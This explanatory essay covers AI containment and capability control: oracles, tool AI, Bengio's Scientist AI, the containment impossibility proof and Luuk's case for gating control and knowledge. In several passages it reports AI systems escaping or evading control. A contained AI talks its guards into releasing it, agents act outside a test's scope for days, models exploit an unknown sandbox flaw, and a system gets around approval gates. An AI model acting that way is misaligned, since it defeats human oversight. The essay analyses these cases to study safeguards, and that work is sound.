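Bostrom regards capability control as temporary and auxiliary. It can protect developers while they build and test a system, but unless they plan to keep it locked away forever, they will eventually have to rely on its goals. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, likewise presents him as arguing that developers need to design a superintelligent system's values because capability control alone will not be effective.

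Competition strengthens this argument. According to the reading-group notes, boxing, stunting and tripwires mostly stall a system, and a less careful developer may then release one without such limits. The notes also include the reply that a limited system might be almost as useful as an unlimited one if people found the right way to work with it, or might at least help them reach a safer position.

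The reply is more convincing for jobs that need few permissions. An office assistant can do nearly all its useful work with a few narrow ones, so its employer gives up little by never widening them. A system that runs a company or directs a research programme needs wide permissions to be worth having, which makes Bostrom's argument much harder to answer.

### Systems that know but do not act

Several researchers have proposed giving a system as much knowledge as possible and almost no power to act. The simplest design is an oracle, which only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines ways to control an oracle and concludes that one might be safer than an unrestricted system but could still be dangerous.

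Also in 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in a critique of the research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His example was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a good route but leaves the driving to the user. A tool works out which action would best serve a given aim and presents it along with the alternatives, whereas an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action.

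In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested dividing work among many AI services, each with a bounded task, limited resources and limited time. A company could combine services for design, testing and translation to get abilities as broad as those of a single general agent, without any component needing to pursue long-term goals of its own. This approach is close to least privilege and has the same problem, since permissions that are harmless individually can allow harm when combined.

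In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories to explain data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both track uncertainty, so the system can report how probable a claim is. Its developers would train it to explain what it observes, not to please people or achieve results in the world.

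A Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for an agent. If the office assistant proposed a payment, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the payment would cause harm. Other software would block the payment if the estimate exceeded a threshold. The company would still have to choose the threshold and explain what counts as harm.

These designs separate knowledge from action in different ways. An oracle depends on a boundary around the system, and a tool depends on leaving the last step to the user. Drexler's services depend on how people divide up the work. The Scientist AI depends on training that produces a system without goals, so it is partly a form of motivation selection.

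### Advice that acts through people

An oracle is permitted only to answer questions, but like the office assistant that writes to the clerk, it has authority over any action its readers take because of its answers. The more often its advice proves right, the less reason they have to question it.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as evidence that a contained AI could persuade its guards to release it. Yudkowsky played the AI in typed conversations and persuaded some of the people playing its guards to let it out. The experiment shows that a person can sometimes do this by text alone, but it had very few participants and Yudkowsky did not publish the conversations, so it gives little idea how often persuasion would work.

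One reply, suggested by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, is to let an oracle answer only "yes" or "no". A single such answer gives the oracle little opportunity to persuade anyone, but a long series of answers gives it more. The restriction also rules out most of the answers that would make an oracle useful, such as a design for a vaccine.

Bostrom suggests building several oracles with slightly different code and information, and showing an answer only if they all agree. This guards against one oracle pursuing a hidden aim, though oracles with similar training might share the same fault.

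Armstrong has since proposed removing the motive for manipulation. On randomly chosen occasions, a machine hides the oracle's answer from everybody and later scores it against what happened. The oracle earns a reward only for these hidden answers, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. The scheme suits predictions that can later be checked, and is less useful for open-ended advice. It also assumes that the oracle pursues only the reward.

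People can rely on an oracle more safely when they can check its answer without trusting it. A small program can verify every step of a formal mathematical proof, whoever wrote it. A manager can check a supplier's account number against the supplier's own records. Nobody can check a ten-year business strategy this way, yet people would most want a superintelligent adviser for such questions.

Even honest advice can do harm if the person asking intends harm. None of these designs can stop users from acting on the system's advice with their own permissions, which is why providers of dangerous knowledge restrict access to vetted users.

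### Why people may want agents anyway

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that only advise will lose out to systems that act. His economic argument is that a person who has to read and carry out every recommendation slows the work down, so a firm whose system trades, negotiates or repairs software by itself will outperform a firm whose system needs a person to act on its advice.

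Branwen also argues that agents will be better at thinking than tools, because an agent can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations deserve more effort, while a tool has to learn from whatever people give it. If he is right, an agent may outperform a tool even at giving advice.

Events of the past few years support the economic part of his prediction. Developers have connected models to tools as soon as the models could use them, and Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Many people evidently would rather delegate than read recommendations.

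Drexler answers that people who want AI to act for them don't necessarily need one agent with broad, lasting goals. A customer who wants a bill paid can use a service that pays bills. Bengio and his colleagues accept that companies will build agents, and propose the Scientist AI as a check on those agents. Neither answer removes the competitive pressure, because a company whose check blocks one profitable action in ten loses money that a rival without the check would keep. Advisory systems are therefore likely to last mainly where mistakes are very expensive, or where the law or customers require a person to decide.

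### What the impossibility proof covers

Some writers have concluded that no safeguard could reliably contain a superintelligent system, and they often cite Alfonseca and colleagues. Their theorem concerns a checking program, Harm(R, D), which would have to determine correctly whether running any program R on any input D would harm people. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that such a checker exists and always finishes.
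2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation and then performs an action known to harm people.
3. HaltHarm does harm only if T finishes, because otherwise it never reaches the second step.
4. The checker's verdict on HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T finishes on I. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine this for every T and I, so the checker cannot exist.

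The proof of the 1976 theorem on leaking permissions uses a similar reduction. Alfonseca and colleagues apply their result to superintelligence by assuming that such a system could run any program and take the state of the world as input. They then ask whether the system is "containable", which they define as there being a control strategy that blocks it when it would do harm and allows it otherwise.

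The task is impossible because the second half of that definition requires the checker to allow every harmless program. The theorem does not rule out a more cautious checker, which could spend a fixed time looking for a proof that a program is safe, approve the program if it finds one, and refuse it if not. This checker always finishes, and if its rules of proof are sound, it never approves a harmful program. It will refuse some harmless ones, such as a version of HaltHarm in which T runs forever but nobody can prove that it does.

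Programmers already use many languages that reject any program that might misuse its data, including some programs that never would. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) describes these checks as trading flexibility for reliability.

Caution will always mean rejecting some safe programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) gives the general result in its title. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains why a search for proofs succeeds in some cases and not in others. A single example is enough to show that a proof exists, so a search can find one if there is one. A claim that a program is safe covers everything the program might ever do, so no number of successful tests can establish it. A proof can, but some safe programs have no proof. A proof also protects people only under certain conditions, including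 that the software checking it has no errors.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre at Cambridge, argues that the containment theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers need to know about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. The response adds that developers could design an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs.

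Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply, arguing that methods for verifying restricted programs, such as those that control trains, are no use for a system that has to deal with epidemics or climate change. CSER answers that even these problems do not require a system to run arbitrary programs. Both sides accept that a complex system may be unpredictable in practice, and CSER calls this a great potential source of risk.

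Even particular cases can take a lot of effort to settle. Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 small programs, each with only five internal states, that researchers believed would never finish, though they could not prove it. In 2024, an online collaboration settled every remaining five-state program with a computer-checked proof. The general question of whether any given program will finish is still undecidable, and six-state programs are far harder to settle than five-state ones.

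### Checking outputs instead of predicting behaviour

An operator can often avoid the prediction problem by checking each output before it takes effect. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a wrapper that does this. A judge function examines the model's output, and if the output fails, the wrapper returns a harmless default answer instead. The combined system's output therefore always passes the judge's check, whatever model is inside.

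The method requires the model to finish, because the judge needs an answer to examine. A single pass through a neural network takes a fixed amount of work, so it always finishes. An agent that calls the model in a loop may never finish, and a judge that approves each step might still reject the whole sequence. Melo and colleagues suggest a fixed limit on the number of steps.

The payment tool's $5,000 cap is a judge in this sense, and it rejects a $6,000 payment however intelligent the assistant is. The cap is easy to write as a program, but a rule against payments that harm anyone is not. Melo and colleagues identify defining the judge as the main practical difficulty. A more capable system may find more ways to cause harm with outputs that satisfy every rule its overseers wrote.

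### Luuk's case for limiting control and knowledge

If overseers cannot foresee everything a capable system might do, they have to decide which of its advantages to limit. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, puts control and knowledge ahead of intelligence. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, represents an agent's impact as:

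impact = IKC + KC + C

Each letter is a score from 0 to 1. I measures intelligence, which Luuk defines as skill at picking the ideas that will pass a test, compared with a rival that has the same knowledge and computing power. K measures the knowledge the agent can use, and C measures control, meaning the actions it has both permission and the means to carry out.

The three terms describe different ways an agent can have an impact. An agent with only control (C) can do damage without understanding anything, like someone pressing buttons at random in a power station. An agent that also has knowledge (KC) can follow a known procedure, and one that has intelligence as well (IKC) can discover something new and use it.

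Every term contains C, so an agent without control has no impact. If all three scores start at 1, the impact is 3. Halving intelligence reduces it to 2.5, halving knowledge to 2, and halving control to 1.5. This ranking follows from how Luuk wrote the formula and is not a finding about AI systems. He describes the formula as an accounting device, not a calibrated law.

The formula also treats the three scores as separate, although the main worry about superintelligence is that it could use its intelligence to gain control. Luuk deals with that possibility separately, as a chain of conditions for a rapid catastrophe: a superintelligent system must exist, have the necessary knowledge or acquire it quickly, quickly turn that knowledge into control over something dangerous, and quickly misuse that control. By "quickly" he means within minutes to a couple of weeks. He hopes to break the chain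 at the steps where the system gains knowledge and control.

### How much faster intelligence makes a search

Luuk argues that intelligence speeds up discovery less than people expect, because someone still has to test each idea. His model compares two agents searching a pool of ideas, some of which would be useful:

M = [b₁ + (1 − b₁)r] / [b₂ + (1 − b₂)r]

- M is how many times faster the more intelligent agent reaches its next useful idea, on average.
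- b₁ is the probability that the more intelligent agent deliberately picks the best available idea. Otherwise, it picks at random.
- b₂ is the same probability for the less intelligent agent.
- r is the share of ideas in the pool that are useful, and so the chance that a random pick succeeds.

Suppose b₁ is 0.9, b₂ is 0.1 and a quarter of the ideas are useful:

M = [0.9 + (0.1 × 0.25)] / [0.1 + (0.9 × 0.25)] = 0.925 / 0.325 ≈ 2.8

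If every idea is useful, M is 1, because even a random choice succeeds. If only 5% are useful, M is about 6.2. As the useful share r approaches zero, M approaches b₁/b₂, which is 9 here. Intelligence therefore helps most when useful ideas are rare, but in this model the advantage never exceeds b₁/b₂.

Luuk also ran a simulation in which agents had to confirm some ideas before they could test others. He compared a digital setting, where a test took one unit of time, with a physical one, where it took 100. In some versions he added ten gates, which are steps that require authorisation. A gated step took 20 times as long as an ordinary test in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one. The ordinary agent had b = 0.1 and the superintelligent agent had b = 0.9. The table gives the average time each agent needed to finish.

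| Setting | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no gates | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, ten gates | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no gates | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, ten gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

The gates cut the superintelligent agent's advantage in the digital setting from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. (The match with the 2.8 in the worked example is a coincidence.) They slowed the superintelligent agent by a factor of 4.9 and the ordinary agent by only 1.6. The ordinary agent was already spending most of its time on useless ideas, so waiting at the gates added proportionally less to its total time.

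### What the simulation leaves open

A superintelligent agent's advantage may still be unsafe after gates reduce it. With all ten gates in place, the superintelligent agent still finished the digital task in 51.5 units, sooner than the ordinary agent did with no gates. Overseers need enough time to notice a problem and respond, and they cannot judge whether they have it from the ratio between the two agents' completion times.

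The figures do not show that limiting control works better than limiting intelligence. In the digital setting without gates, replacing the superintelligent agent with the ordinary one raises the time from 10.5 to 90.3, while adding gates instead raises it only to 51.5. The physical setting shows the same pattern. Luuk acknowledges that lower intelligence delays progress in every scenario, so he needs other arguments to support his ranking.

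Luuk mainly argues that if a system is improving itself rapidly, nobody will be able to reduce its intelligence in time, and if it is improving slowly enough for people to intervene, limits on control and knowledge will work too. But developers can limit intelligence in advance by not building the stronger system, just as they must set up controls in advance. Luuk's better objection is that limiting intelligence makes the system less useful and leaves other developers free to build a stronger one, which Bostrom also saw as a weakness of stunting.

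The ceiling on M depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Luuk's ordinary agent picks the best idea deliberately 10% of the time. If the true figure were 0.09%, the ceiling would be 1,000. In the simulation's ungated digital setting, an agent that weak took 77 times as long as the superintelligent one.

Luuk's strongest assumption is that a test takes the same time whoever designs it. A brilliant scientist may think of an experiment that settles many questions at once, or build an instrument that makes later tests much faster. Luuk replies that people would have to test the new method too, but he concedes that the simulation leaves out the time the method would save afterwards.

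In the simulation, a gate imposes a delay that no agent can avoid, so the results can't show whether a capable system would get around it. The gates also never refuse a request. A real 30-second approval step would delay a fast digital agent by far more than 20 times the length of one test, but it might approve nearly every request.

### Digital speed, persuasion and fatal flaws

Luuk's argument is strongest for physical inventions, such as a new material, where tests take weeks or months. He agrees that software can test ideas in moments and that a digital catastrophe could therefore be fast. He answers that control matters even more in that case and that operators should "put physics in the loop", for example by requiring a hardware key or the approval of several people for critical actions.

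He also admits that no such measure can stop an agent that works entirely through digital systems if it gets past the safeguards and acts before anyone responds. This is a large exception, because mail, payments and code are all digital, and in one of the 2026 incidents agents were active outside the test's scope for three days before an alert. Physical gates could protect a power station or a very large transfer, but a company that put one on every email would lose most of the benefit of having an agent.

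On persuasion, Luuk replies that manipulating one person should not be enough. If a critical action needs two people, each with a separate way to verify the request, the system cannot gain control through a single conversation. This is a good answer for well-designed organisations, but it depends on how carefully people check. In Anthropic's coding study, 86.4% of testers failed to refuse a dangerous command. Two such people judging independently would both have missed it about 75% of the time (0.864² ≈ 0.75). More careful reviewers would do better, but a superintelligent system would presumably be more persuasive than a bare command on a screen.

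A more capable system might also get around limits on its knowledge through inference. Bostrom argued that a superintelligent system could infer a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk replies that reasoning about the physical world still has to wait for confirmation, noting that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. This reply holds for new science but not for an existing secret that has left traces in other records, such as Ana's salary, because the system can find it without an experiment.

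The most sweeping objection is that every sufficiently complex system contains a fatal flaw, and that a superintelligence would find it. Luuk accepts that if this were true, limits on control would be futile and people could rely only on the AI's motives, but he denies that it follows from superintelligence alone. The AI would have to find the flaw, get the information and permissions needed to exploit it, and act before anyone responded. Whether it could do so depends on how people built the system it is attacking.

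Luuk is right that the objection is an assumption, but the opposite view is an assumption too. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, yet its models still used a flaw that nobody knew about. Luuk's case is stronger when the part that enforces the limit is small enough to verify. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the code of seL4, an operating-system kernel built on capability tokens, matched its specification. A system cannot find a violation that such a proof rules out, however intelligent it is. However, the proof depended on the hardware working correctly, and a specification can allow something that its writers did not foresee.
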